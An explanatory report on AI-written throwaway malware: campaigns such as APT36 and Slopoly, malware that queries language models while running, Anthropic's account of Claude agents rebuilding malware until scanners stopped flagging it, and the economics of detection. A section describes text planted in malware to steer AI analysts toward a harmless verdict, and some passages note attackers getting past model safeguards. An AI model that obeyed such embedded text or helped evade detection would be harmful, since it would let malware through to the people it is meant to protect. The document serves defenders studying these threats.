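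An attacker can also avoid the problem of a new address by using an old, trusted one. VPNCentral's *‘Vibe-coded’ malware campaign uses fake tools, CDNs, and file hosts* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company McAfee into a campaign that disguised malware as popular software. Of more than 100 working download links McAfee identified, about 61 were on the chat platform Discord. A few dozen malicious links hardly affect the reputation of a service with so much harmless traffic, and blocking the whole service cuts off legitimate users. The same applies to command and control, the channel between attackers and their malware. The Pakistan-based group in Schipor and colleagues' study ran this channel through trusted cloud services.

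Defenders can respond by keeping a separate record for each link or account. CAMP did something similar with providers that let many people register names under one shared domain, treating each name as a separate site. But a new account has no history, so the defender must again decide how to treat something unknown.

### Allowing, warning, delaying, isolating or blocking

An organization can't avoid that decision, and each option puts the cost on different people.

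| Policy for an unknown program | What happens | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It runs, and behavioral detection watches it | The first victims, if it is malicious |
| Warn | The user decides whether to run it | Users, who may guess wrong, and new developers, who lose customers |
| Delay | The security software holds it for a time | Anyone who needs it now |
| Isolate | It runs in a sandbox, away from the user's files | The organization, which pays for the system, and users who find it inconvenient |
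| Block | It doesn't run unless someone approves it | Staff with unusual needs, and the administrators who handle their requests |

Bad Rabbit infected its first nine victims because unknown files were allowed to run before the cloud service reached a firm verdict. Holding the files until then could have protected these victims, but it would also have delayed everyone with a harmless unknown program.

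Delaying an unknown file gives defenders time to learn from what happens to other people who receive it. If an attacker made the file for a single victim, nobody else will report it and it will be just as unknown the next day, so the delay helps only if the defender uses it to analyze the file, for example in a sandbox.

Warnings are less disruptive than blocks, but they leave the decision to someone who may have just been tricked into wanting to run the program. Companies can set SmartScreen so that employees cannot bypass its warnings. However, SmartScreen mainly checks downloads, and programs that arrive in other ways may never trigger it. A stricter Windows 11 feature, Smart App Control, checks all program files and blocks unsigned ones unless they have a good reputation.

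The strictest policy is application allowlisting, where only approved programs, or programs from approved publishers, can run. It blocks a disposable file, however well disguised, because the organization never approved it. Allowlisting cannot stop an attacker who misuses an approved program, and someone has to keep the list up to date. Rajab and colleagues thought it could work well inside companies but was impractical for the public because so much software exists.

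Blocking unknown programs by default also suits some computers much better than others. Li and colleagues found that almost 40% of machines had few or no files that were unique to them, and that certain programs typical of tightly controlled or special-purpose systems were a strong sign of such a machine. Blocking would probably cause little trouble on a payment terminal, but it could interrupt work all day on a programmer's computer, especially if an AI agent keeps trying to run new programs. A company can therefore block by default on most of its computers and use isolation or closer monitoring on the rest.

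Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) announces a plan for Windows to run only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default, though users and administrators will be able to override this. An attacker would then need a publisher's identity as well as a new file, and a language model can't generate that identity. But stolen identities would become more valuable. Lawrence warns that criminals are eager to misuse legitimate publishers' certificates, and malware signed with one can benefit from the publisher's good record until somebody notices.

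## Campaigns that used AI-written throwaway malware

Attackers have used AI-written malware against governments and businesses, according to several security companies that investigated the break-ins. The clearest case of high-volume production is that of APT36, a Pakistan-based espionage group that made new variants every day. Most other published cases involve one or a few scripts that investigators found on a victim's network.

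### APT36 and "distributed denial of detection"

APT36, also called Transparent Tribe, used to depend mainly on ready-made hacking frameworks. In March 2026, Schipor and colleagues reported that it had added a large collection of AI-written programs. Its main targets were the Indian government and Indian embassies, and it also attacked the Afghan government and several private businesses. The group was looking for army personnel files and documents on foreign policy and defense.

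The study describes only 14 programs by name, so most of the daily variants were probably revisions of a few programs. The group wrote them in at least six programming languages. Three of these (Crystal, Nim and Zig) are rare, and many security products have few rules for them. However, ZigShell appears to be a direct translation of CrystalShell from Crystal into Zig. The operators controlled one mainly through the chat service Discord and the other through Slack, but the commands had almost the same format. A signature for CrystalShell's code might well have missed ZigShell, but an analyst who read the messages would have seen the connection.

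The group infected most of the identified victims with several implants (programs that give an attacker continuing access), each written in a different programming language and using its own communication channel. If defenders found and removed one, the attackers could return through another.

Schipor and colleagues call the group's reliance on volume "distributed denial of detection", by analogy with a denial-of-service attack. The variants don't have to be especially hard to detect if there are too many for defenders to deal with in the time they have. The strategy works best against defenders who write a separate signature for each file.

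Many of the programs had serious bugs. One was meant to steal passwords from web browsers, but its developers had left a template's placeholder where the attackers' server address should have been, so it could never send the passwords to them. CrystalShell's command for checking whether an infected computer was still online reset the time of last contact, so the computer always appeared to be online. Schipor and colleagues consider such mistakes typical of code that is "syntactically correct but logically unfinished".

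People still did the hacking by hand. Investigators found frequent typing errors in the commands that operators sent through CrystalShell and ZigShell. The operators explored victims' networks, took screenshots, recorded audio and copied sensitive files to cloud storage that they controlled. The commands began on December 8, 2025 and were still arriving when the investigators wrote their report. Despite their faults, the AI-written programs supported espionage for weeks or months.

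Bitdefender's verdict of "technical regression" fairly describes the tools, which were less stable than the frameworks the group had used before. But Schipor and colleagues also say that volume, combined with trusted cloud services, can make even mediocre code highly successful. They don't say what security software the victims had, so it is unclear whether the variants got past modern products or only outdated ones.

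The investigators attribute the campaign to APT36 with only medium confidence, based mainly on the mix of established frameworks and a loader seen in earlier campaigns. The newer programs contained file paths with a common Hindu name, which the investigators suspect the attackers chose to mislead them. The best evidence of who was behind the campaign came from tools the attackers had reused, which supports IBM's concern about attribution.

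### Slopoly

IBM's X-Force team found a script called Slopoly in early 2026 while investigating a ransomware attack by Hive0163, a criminal group that steals data in bulk and extorts its victims. The script sent the attackers basic information about a server, checked regularly for new commands and ran them. X-Force rated it "mediocre at best", but the group used it to keep access to the server for more than a week.

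It is unclear how much Slopoly, the AI-written script, contributed to the ransomware attack, which might have gone much the same way without it. The attackers first broke in by tricking someone into running a malicious script, which installed malware they had used before. They had several other ways into the network by the time they added Slopoly, so X-Force suspects they were testing it under real conditions. Investigators couldn't recover any of the commands the attackers ran through it.

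Slopoly's code comments described it as polymorphic, but it could not change itself. X-Force thinks a separate program, called a builder, produced each copy and filled in details such as a timestamp and an identification number. The builder may also have varied function names. Malware authors have long used such builders, and changing the timestamp alone gives each copy a different hash. If X-Force is right, any variation between copies of Slopoly came from ordinary automation, even though a model probably wrote the code.

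X-Force could not identify the model, but judged from the quality of the code that it was not among the more advanced ones. The script's variable names made its malicious purpose obvious, so either the model had no safeguards against writing malware or the attackers got around them.

### One-off scripts in ordinary break-ins

The script from the June 3 intrusion is a better example of disposable malware, because the investigators doubt that anyone will use exactly the same file again. According to Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, the attacker ran the script within minutes of logging in, to map the victim's users and computers. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a legitimate program for moving files to cloud storage, which Huntress often sees in data thefts, and then a known tool for finding shared folders. Huntress treats the incident as a data theft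 but doesn't say what the victim lost, who the attacker was or which model wrote the script.

Attackers usually map a network with well-known tools that security software recognizes instantly. A one-off script avoids that detection, but only during the mapping step. The company's logs had recorded the script's text, so Huntress could still reconstruct it in full after it was used.

Huntress had already seen several attackers struggle with AI-written scripts the year before. In one case from Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025*, an intruder at a nonprofit tried to steal passwords from its backup software, but the script failed to run. Another attacker needed three attempts to produce a working data stealer:

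1. The first script was supposed to steal accounting-software logins and send them through the messaging service Telegram, but it contained no code for using Telegram.
2. A day later, the attacker changed the web addresses to those of a cryptocurrency exchange. The script still searched for accounting data, so it collected nothing.
3. The third script looked for signs of online banking in the victim's browser history, and it worked.

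Faulty code hinders an attacker less when the next attempt takes only a day. This attacker followed the same rebuild loop that Anthropic reported, but slowly, by hand, and without the testing that would have caught the first two failures before they reached a victim. Each failed attempt also gave defenders another chance to notice the intrusion, which Huntress contained after detecting unusual use of a remote-access tool.

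### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Malware that contacts a model during an attack has attracted a lot of attention, but much of it is experimental.

| Program | What the model supplies | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Commands for collecting documents and system information | A Russian operation against Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the program's own code | None, and the program was unfinished |
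| PromptLock | Scripts for searching, stealing and encrypting files | None, because it was an academic prototype |
| HONESTCUE | Code for fetching and running more malware | None, and it was probably a proof of concept |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | A decision about what to do next | None confirmed |
| NIK C2 | Analysis of stolen data when the attacker asks for it | An active attacker server |

CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported **LameHug**, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, in July 2025. According to Splunk, a security software company that analyzed the program, CERT-UA found that the attackers had disguised it as an AI image generator and emailed it to their targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group says LameHug was the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. In its account, Google doesn't say how many people ran the program or what the attackers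 took.

A static signature for LameHug's own file could work however much the model's replies varied, because the replies didn't change the file. The signature could stop working if the developers changed the program themselves, and Google did find newer samples that they had disguised more heavily. Varied replies would matter only to a defense that looked for the exact wording of a command. The replies may have varied little, because the requests that Google published were fixed and gave exact instructions on what to collect and where to save it, but Google doesn't report comparing the replies.

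**PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock** never directly endangered anyone, as far as the public evidence shows. Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025 and couldn't link it to a known group, though its filenames resembled those that financially motivated criminals use. PromptLock, discovered by the security company ESET, is ransomware that has a model write its scripts during the attack. It was an academic prototype.

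**HONESTCUE** comes closer to disposable malware than most of these programs. It prompts Gemini to write part of its code and runs that code in memory, without saving it as a file that a scanner could collect. Google Threat Intelligence Group found it in September 2025. A single VirusTotal account had uploaded many slightly different samples, possibly to see whether antivirus products would detect them. Google thinks one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

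The two newest examples come from Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes **CLOSEDQUORUM**, malware that queries up to four commercial AI models for its next action and follows the most common answer. It has no built-in way for a person to send it commands. Talos linked its developer to posts on criminal forums. The public version contained placeholders instead of working access keys, so Talos could not observe the whole system in action.

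**NIK C2** is a more conventional framework, in which an attacker controls the infected computer and can send requests to an OpenAI model through it, for example to analyze stolen data (Raghuprasad, 2026). Talos found a server running the framework and concluded with moderate confidence that it was fully functional and not just a demonstration. The live server shows that somebody is operating the system, but not how many victims there are, if any.

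This kind of malware has grown more slowly than some researchers expected. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that Fetterman expected a boom after LameHug, but about a year later could find only around nine named families, some of them research prototypes. He has since found about 20 more samples with a new search tool.

### Why depending on a provider is a weakness

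Malware that uses a hosted model usually has to carry the provider's address, an access key for an account, and the text of its request. Defenders can search for all three. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a tool that does this using information already extracted from samples, without downloading or running the malware. Many legitimate programs also contain a provider's address, so CAIRN treats the address only as a sign that AI is present and looks for other features that, combined with it, suggest malicious use.

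The access key also lets the provider shut the malware down, even if the malware rewrites its own code. The hourly version of PROMPTFLUX was meant to change its whole source code, but each rewrite had to keep the same key to contact Gemini again. A defender could have searched for that key in every rewrite, and Google could have disabled them all by canceling it. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the accounts and other assets behind the program before it was capable of an attack.

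Attackers can work around losing access to a model provider, and some of the methods are already in use. LameHug probably relied on stolen keys. An attacker who loses one can steal another, but copies of the malware already on victims' computers would still need to receive the new key. CLOSEDQUORUM can keep working if one of its model providers cuts it off, because it can query the others. LameHug used an open-weight model, so its operators could have run it on their own server without an outside provider, but the malware would then have had to contact an unfamiliar address instead of a well-known AI service.

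Cutting off an account also requires someone to notice the abuse. HONESTCUE's built-in request is for ordinary-looking code, and Google says the request would probably not seem malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

None of this helps against malware that a model finished writing before the attack. If a provider had banned the people who made Slopoly or CrystalShell, the copies on victims' computers would have kept running.

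### How investigators decide that AI wrote a program

In most of these cases, investigators inferred that the attacker had used a model, based on the code or on files the attacker left behind. Some of these clues are much stronger evidence than others.

| Clue | Where it appeared | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Saved requests to a model | Computers that Cisco Talos examined | The attacker planted them, or used the model for something else |
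| Traces of an AI code editor | APT36's project files | The developer wrote some of the code by hand |
| A title that reads like the end of a chatbot conversation | The June 2026 script | The author writes that way |
| An example value that nobody replaced | The June 2026 script and an APT36 program | The author copied code from a website |
| Tidy comments, uniform log messages or emoji | Slopoly and several APT36 programs | A careful programmer wrote it |
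| Features that the code describes but doesn't have | Slopoly and the scripts from 2025 | The author was boasting or hadn't finished |

Saved requests to AI models are the most direct evidence of AI assistance. Cisco Talos studied such records and found attackers who had got past the models' safeguards and were using the models to write code. The editor traces in APT36's files are also strong evidence, and they are part of why Schipor and colleagues call the evidence of AI assistance "conclusive". Schipor and colleagues are much less certain about who the attackers were.

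Huntress is equally confident about the June script, but some of its evidence is weaker. It says the most glaring sign of AI is an example server name that the attacker forgot to change. In Zorz's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye, a threat intelligence executive at HUMAN Security, says malware authors have always left such placeholders in code they copied from the internet. The placeholder shows that the attacker didn't write that part of the script, but it could have come from a website just as easily as from a chatbot. The clues are better evidence of AI when taken together. The script had the "FULLY FIXED" title, tried five different methods to find one server, and summarized the information it had collected in a neatly formatted web page, a feature that a thief had little reason to want.

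Arctic Wolf found an even more specific clue in some of its samples, the markers that a chatbot with web search uses to cite its sources. A person would have no reason to type these into a program. Huntress also checked one of its 2025 scripts with an AI tool, which flagged it as machine-written. That result adds little evidence, because the tool was judging the same code that the analysts had already found suspicious.

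Compiling a program turns readable code into a file that the computer can run directly, and many clues to AI authorship disappear in the process. Kaye notes that comments are lost, although log messages and emoji may remain. IBM expects AI authorship to be much harder to recognize in compiled malware than in scripts. Slopoly and all of the Huntress examples were scripts or similarly readable code. Many of APT36's programs were compiled but still had emoji in their text. An attacker who removed the emoji and left no project files behind would have given investigators much less evidence.

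Sophos reviewed 86 cases that its staff had initially marked as involving AI between July 2025 and June 2026, and confirmed adversarial use of AI in only 34.

### What the cases establish together

Attackers use AI-written throwaway malware in real operations. APT36 used it to spy on governments, and the June intruder used a script made for that intrusion. Hive0163 also used Slopoly in an attack, although nobody knows whether the group discarded it afterward.

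The cases don't show that AI made any of these attacks possible. APT36 and Hive0163 had other malware that already worked, and the June intruder could have used a standard tool to map the network. AI may have saved the attackers time or helped them avoid a signature, but measuring how much it helped would require knowing how they would have fared without it.

Most of the published examples are also crude, partly because crude examples are the easiest to recognize as AI-written. Suppose that attackers use 100 AI-written programs, half of them crude and half well made, and that investigators recognize AI's role in 80% of the crude ones but only 10% of the others. They would identify 40 crude programs and five well-made ones, so almost 90% of the known cases would be crude, compared with half of all the programs. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in recognition rates would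 skew the known cases in a similar way.

Some AI-written malware appears to be better made. When Zorz asked about malware written with AI, Kaye cited VoidLink, a framework that the security company Check Point disclosed, as an example written fully by AI. She said she had not knowingly analyzed anything like it in her current job. Cisco Talos had already reported a group using VoidLink in its campaigns. But attackers usually build frameworks to use repeatedly, so VoidLink isn't good evidence that attackers throw away well-made malware.

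AI developers can partly avoid the problem of recognizing AI-written malware, because they can see what people ask their models to do instead of having to guess from the finished code. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not seen government-backed groups gain any breakthrough capability from AI. This is useful evidence that investigators were not missing a great deal of advanced AI-written malware at the time. But Google can see requests only to its own models, and the assessment is now ten months old.

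## Automated rebuilding after detection and what it costs each side

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an espionage group had used Claude agents to rework detected malware until security products no longer flagged it. Analysts could not have discovered this rebuild loop from malware samples alone.

Anthropic concludes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders". A new detection used to slow attackers down because they had to replace their tools. If agents can do that quickly and cheaply, defenders have to write another detection almost at once. The claim depends on how quickly and cheaply each side can respond to the other, and Anthropic's report gives no figures for speed or cost.

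### The GTG-20006 campaign

Anthropic counted more than 20 organizations targeted by a group it calls GTG-20006, including government ministries, embassies, think tanks and defense companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Some may have appeared only in the group's plans or early scouting, so the number of break-ins may be lower. The confirmed thefts include email from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

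Much of this did not depend on malware. The group got in mainly by tricking people into giving it access to their cloud email accounts, and it used stolen credentials to reach the identity records. The thefts are therefore weak evidence of how well the rebuild loop worked.

People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The agents did most of the routine work, and some jobs ran on a schedule without anyone involved. The group used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

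The company says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments identify as part of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. One operator spoke Russian, and the group's methods and choice of targets also fit. In July, Microsoft (2026) had already attributed part of the campaign, the infection of travelers' computers through hotel Wi-Fi, to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with that investigation, so the two attributions are not fully independent.

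### What outsiders have confirmed

Microsoft confirms much of the campaign but does not describe a rebuild loop. It found that AI supported a significant portion of the group's operations and that the group was rapidly changing its main Windows malware. Comments in another program referred to specific Microsoft detections, so its author was trying to defeat them. However, the group also had a control panel where an operator could choose options and produce a new build, so it could have produced new files frequently without an automated loop.

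Over 25 days, the security company ReversingLabs received five builds of the group's stager, a small program that fetches the rest of the malware. All five had different hashes, but fuzzy hashing sorted them into two code variants. ReversingLabs thinks this fits Anthropic's account but acknowledges that its data cannot show whether AI produced the builds.

Anthropic doesn't name the security products or say how often a rebuilt version got past them or how long each round took. It says the agents "were designed to" continue until the malware was undetected, which describes only what the group intended.

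Malware that passes an attacker's own tests can still fail on a victim's computer. Rapid7, another security company, investigated an operator who used generative AI to help test and deliver malware, after somebody ran one of the operator's files and Rapid7's monitoring service raised an alert. The alert eventually led investigators to a server where the operator had left the test files exposed.

Researchers have questioned such reports before. After Anthropic described a largely AI-run espionage campaign in November 2025, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group said he would like to see logs that verified it, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Martin (2026) says in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that experts largely applauded the September 2026 report, which includes technical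 details security teams can use but no overall figures on how much misuse the company detects.

Those details can help a defender recognize the group's servers and files, but they can't confirm what the agents did. The best evidence of that is in Anthropic's records, so evidence for the loop currently depends on one company's account. Anthropic may benefit from making its models and investigators look capable, but it also had to admit that spies used its product. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, told his followers that the public knows about the case only because Anthropic investigated it. He warned that companies will stop sharing such findings if nobody rewards or requires disclosure, Martin reports.

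### How long rebuilt malware stays undetected

The missing times matter because they determine what fraction of the time the malware is undetected. In a simple model, a detection reaches customers a time *D* after the attackers start using a new version, and the attackers then take a time *R* to put a replacement into use. Each version is undetected for *D* and then detected for *R*, so the fraction is *D*/(*D* + *R*).

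| Detection time *D* | Replacement time *R* | Share of time undetected | Detections needed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 14 days | 7% | 24 |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 96% | 350 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 4,380 |
| 14 minutes | 1 hour | 19% | 7,100 |

An attacker who needs two weeks to replace malware spends most of the time with tools that security products recognize. If replacement takes only an hour, the malware is undetected most of the time, even though the defenders are no slower than before. If the defenders also cut their detection time to an hour, the malware is undetected half the time. The last row uses the 14 minutes that Microsoft's cloud service took to start blocking Bad Rabbit in 2017.

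The attacker has little more to gain by rebuilding faster. With *D* at 24 hours, cutting *R* from an hour to six minutes raises the undetected share only from 96% to 99.6%. Beyond that point, the share depends almost entirely on the defenders' speed.

The most important assumption is that every replacement gets past detection. The security company LevelBlue found nine variants of one stager, all built from the same template, and published a rule that flags the template. If the attackers kept the template, a product with that rule could detect a tenth variant as soon as it arrived, so *D* for that variant would be zero.

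Occasional failures don't help defenders much if the attacker can see them in testing and try again. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and *D* is 24 hours. If nine in ten attempts fail, a working replacement takes ten hours on average and the malware is still undetected 71% of the time. If 99 in 100 fail, a replacement takes 100 hours and the share falls to 19%. A pattern therefore has to catch nearly all replacements to slow this attacker down, unless the failures show up only on victims' computers, where each one could expose the operation.

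The model also leaves out other defenses that could stop the attack, such as reputation warnings and behavioral detection. So 96% is the share of time when security products don't recognize the file, and the attack's chance of success may be much lower.

The model also treats *D* as the same for every customer, although some computers receive updates late, and it ignores how long the attacker needs. A thief who can finish in an hour may not care about a detection that arrives the next day, but an espionage group that wants to stay for months has to replace the malware on each victim's computer before the detection gets there.

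ReversingLabs received five builds in 25 days, an average of about six days apart. If each one replaced a detected version and detections took 24 hours to reach customers, the malware would have been undetected about 16% of the time. If detections took five days, the share would be 80%. ReversingLabs may also have missed some builds, and the group may have made others for different targets without waiting for a detection. The real share can't be estimated reliably without published data on both detection and rebuild times.

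### Whether the cost has moved to defenders

In the fake antivirus campaign of 2012, defenders who relied on hashes already spent more on each new file than the attackers did, so AI can't have created that imbalance. The claim that AI gives attackers this advantage is more interesting for broader signatures, which match features that used to take attackers real work to change.

Anthropic also argues more narrowly that AI threatens defenders' ability to impose costs "via static detections alone". This claim is easier to defend because it leaves room for checks that don't depend on recognizing the file. Even so, the evidence from the files is mixed, since blocking the five builds that ReversingLabs saw would have taken five hashes but perhaps only two good patterns. At least in that small collection, most of the rebuilding seems to have changed less than the number of hashes suggests.

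Defenders can sometimes recognize malware even after extensive rebuilding. *EggStreme Malware* (Zavadovschi) describes a family that Bitdefender first exposed in September 2025 and kept monitoring. By November 2026 its developers had rebuilt it, but Bitdefender could still identify it as the same family. These dates don't show how long the rebuild took, because the new version may have been in use well before Bitdefender wrote about it.

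The economic argument is plausible for attackers. Anthropic says automation reduces the labor and skill each campaign needs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were once barely worth attacking become worthwhile. But GTG-20006 still had to pay for servers, keep finding ways to reach its victims, and hold on to accounts that Anthropic could close.

The most profitable criminals don't seem to be in a hurry to adopt AI, either. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) finds that newer and smaller crews are experimenting with agents that automate break-ins, while affiliates of leading ransomware operations such as Akira and Qilin are notably absent from the tools' users. If AI had transformed the economics of hacking, one might expect these groups to adopt it early, though they may just be satisfied with methods that already make them money.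 These tools also automate intrusions, so their slow adoption is only indirect evidence about automated rebuilding.

A proper test of the claim would compare what a replacement costs the attacker with what the next detection costs the defender. Suppose, for illustration, that a rebuild costs $20 in computing and a detection costs $200 in analysts' time. The attacker can make a security company spend ten dollars for every dollar of their own. If automation cut the cost of a detection to $10, the defender would have the advantage. The security company can also spread its cost over all its customers, and a good pattern may detect other attackers' malware that uses the same code.

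The qualifier "at least in theory" matters because Anthropic has good evidence only that a capable group built a loop that could make detections outdated sooner. It hasn't shown that the group outpaced defenders, or that defenders now bear more of the total burden.

### Why defenders automate analysis

Defenders can't control *R*, but they can reduce *D*, though doing so by hand quickly becomes impractical. If an analyst needs two hours to examine a file and write a rule, *D* can't fall below two hours. Responding 4,380 times a year at that pace would take 8,760 hours, the work of more than four full-time analysts, for a single malware family.

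AI agents can now do at least some of this work. For Rogue Authority's *One VHDX kit, five lures* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 analyzed a phishing kit and wrote the report. It compared five builds and found the same underlying programs in each, with only details such as names and server addresses changed. An analyst would make the same comparison before writing a pattern for the whole kit. Microsoft also sells AI tools that analyze suspicious files and scripts.

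These examples are better evidence of what AI can do than of how quickly or accurately it works. A company that wants to publish rules automatically needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, which can't be judged from one good report. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security told Zorz that a person on her team reviews every conclusion before it goes out.

Human review catches mistakes, but the time it takes is part of *D*. If an agent finishes in five minutes and its report then waits 55 minutes for an analyst, the detection still takes an hour. A faster agent would save at most five minutes. To save more, the company would have to hire more reviewers or decide which rules are safe enough to release without review.

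Releasing rules without review could cause many false alarms. Suppose a company's customers encounter 300,000 new harmless files a day, and each automatically written rule wrongly matches one in 100,000 of them. One rule would cause three false alarms a day, which may be tolerable. But if the attacker takes an hour to rebuild the malware after each detection, and the company takes an hour to detect each new version and write a rule for it, the company adds 12 rules a day. After a month it would have 360 rules and about 1,080 false alarms a day from one malware family. It could retire the older rules, but attackers sometimes reuse old malware.

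Defenders can reduce this problem by releasing different kinds of rules at different speeds. A company can safely release an exact hash as soon as it is confident the file is malicious. The hash protects customers from that version while the company tests a broader pattern that may catch the next version.

### Malware that tries to mislead AI analysts

Some attackers now add text to their malware that has no effect when the program runs and is meant only to influence AI models that analyze the file. The text might, for example, falsely describe the program as harmless. A model can wrongly treat this text as an instruction because its input combines the analyst's question with the file's contents.

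*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) tracks text added to malware to steer a model's analysis, using 84 samples from four malware families that Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the most effective methods steered the analysis in the attacker's favor about 35% of the time. An attacker can't count on that, but the text takes almost no effort to add. A 35% failure rate is also far too high for a company that lets a model clear files without any other check.

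Text that tells an AI analyst what to conclude must be readable for a model to act on it. Fetterman points out that defenders can therefore always detect it, and Cisco Talos searches for such text. Nine scripts by at least four actors contain the same wording, copied verbatim from an earlier program, so a conventional text pattern could catch all of them. Developers of harmless software have little reason to include such text, although security researchers may use it in their own tests.

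Fetterman thinks defenders can keep using AI for analysis, but he recommends building the tools so that a model always treats text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Defenders can also use checks that don't read the text, such as running the file in a sandbox.

Defenders also need a rule that a failed or refused analysis never counts as a clean verdict. A model might run out of time on a large file, return unusable output, or refuse because the contents look like a request for help with hacking. If the security software then lets the file through, an attacker can get malware past it by stopping the model from finishing, without having to make the malware look harmless.

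When AI analysis of a file fails, the software should record the file as unknown, as Google's CAMP did with programs it had never analyzed, and send it for another kind of analysis or to a person. This will delay some harmless files, and an attacker could overwhelm the analysts by submitting many files that cause failures. A company therefore needs to monitor how often its AI analysis fails and have enough capacity elsewhere to handle the files it couldn't analyze.

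## How much AI-written malware reaches victims and how often scanners miss it

To plan its defenses well, a security company needs to know how much AI-written malware its customers encounter and how much of it scanners miss. The two largest public counts seem to conflict. Unit 42 found only 12 of its 405 AI-linked samples on customers' computers, while signature-based antivirus detected nothing in 39% of Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files. Both companies sell endpoint protection, and both conclude that products like theirs can handle the threat.

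### Two counts that measure different things

| | Unit 42 | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 405 | 22,331 |
| Where they came from | Its own sandbox reports, VirusTotal and published research | Several malware collections |
| What qualified | Any link to AI, even just the branding | Traces of a model in the code, or code that uses one |
| Period | Endpoint data from December 2024 to June 2025 | Files from February 2025 to February 2026 |
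| Evidence of real use | 12 files (3%) on customers' computers | 1.4% linked to known attackers or targeted attacks |

Both counts can be right. Unit 42 started with a list of files and checked whether its customers had encountered them. Arctic Wolf searched malware collections for files that looked AI-written, whether or not anyone had used them in an attack. These collections include uploads from researchers and security teams, so Arctic Wolf could find many such files even if very few had reached victims.

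The 3% and the 1.4% also measure different things. Arctic Wolf's 1.4% is about 310 files that it could link to attackers it already knew about. It says the rest came overwhelmingly from unknown or less skilled authors, some of whom may have infected many people without being named by any security company.

### What Unit 42 found on customers' computers

The 12 samples that reached customers are not 12 examples of AI-written malware. Eight are builds of the FunkSec ransomware, which several researchers think a model partly wrote. (Unit 42's text describes seven builds, but its list of hashes has eight.) The other four are:

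- Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app that gives attackers access to the computer
- an installer that poses as Dropbox and delivers a backdoor called Oyster
- Rhadamanthys, a program that steals information, which attackers delivered through a series of steps involving AI
- a file that poses as part of a Chinese security product, which Unit 42 included because attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded bait

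Unit 42 suggests that attackers use AI to write installers like the Dropbox one, but it doesn't say that a model wrote the other three. AI may therefore have written as few as eight of the 12 samples, all from one family.

A count of files also doesn't show how far each one spread. Recipe Lister appeared at more than 50 organizations and set off over 9,600 alerts, but in the total of 12 it counts the same as a FunkSec build that may have reached a single computer.

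Unit 42 says its company's products blocked every sample. It also says the endpoint product raised an alert for every FunkSec build that "executed on an endpoint", so some builds apparently began to run before the software stopped them. All 12 samples triggered alerts, which is a good result, but the test was small. A product that misses one malware family in five would still catch five out of five about a third of the time.

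The 393 samples that never appeared on a customer's computer fall into three groups. The largest is demonstration and research code. Some of these programs were set up to attack only the computer they ran on or a private network, and many came from folders with names like "research". Security teams uploaded a second group while testing their defenses, often sending the same file several times during business hours. Most of the collection was therefore probably never meant for victims.

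The third group is ordinary malware with AI branding, which Unit 42 calls a real threat to the people who download it. None of these samples appeared in telemetry from its customers' computers, but that is weak evidence that they had no victims, because they may well have infected someone else.

It is also unclear whether 3% is low compared with conventional malware. In Verizon's 2016 data, only about one hash in 190 appeared at more than one organization. If conventional malware is still that scattered, most samples from a public collection would be missing from any one company's telemetry, whether or not AI wrote them. Unit 42 could have checked by looking up 405 conventional samples of the same age, but it reports no such comparison.

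The endpoint data was also 14 months old when Unit 42 published its count, so it could not include samples created after June 2025. The company's researchers have reported more serious activity since then. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes spies who used AI and custom malware against government systems.

A count of AI-written files can also miss attacks that depend heavily on AI, because an agent that uses existing tools leaves no AI-written malware to count. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which AI agents automated break-ins using standard tools.

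This may explain why Unit 42 sounded much more alarmed only two days after publishing its count. It warned that AI had given attackers the advantage and that organizations were unprepared for what was coming (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). The warning was about attacks that use AI agents, so it doesn't contradict a low count of AI-written files.

### What Arctic Wolf's search could find

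Emoji in batch files, which are lists of Windows commands, accounted for 30% of the matches from Arctic Wolf's YARA rules, the largest share. Another 18% came from packaged Python programs that looked AI-written, 9% from emoji in other code, and 5% from heavily commented batch files.

These rules miss any program whose author removed the traces, and they also flag programs written by people who use emoji. Two other rules checked for code that contacts a model (8%) or contains an access key for one (7%). Those two rules identify programs that use AI, but a person could have written those programs.

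Arctic Wolf chose 92 scripts for closer study, favoring variety, unusual behavior and distinctive clues to who had made them. In a subset it reviewed by hand, more than half of the filenames began with "deepseek_", after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Because the selection favored distinctive clues, that share can't show how much of the whole collection came from DeepSeek's models.

Arctic Wolf attributes a jump in malware to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. The company's monthly count rose from 155 files in February to 1,441 in March. But the count began after R1's release, so there is no earlier period to compare it with.

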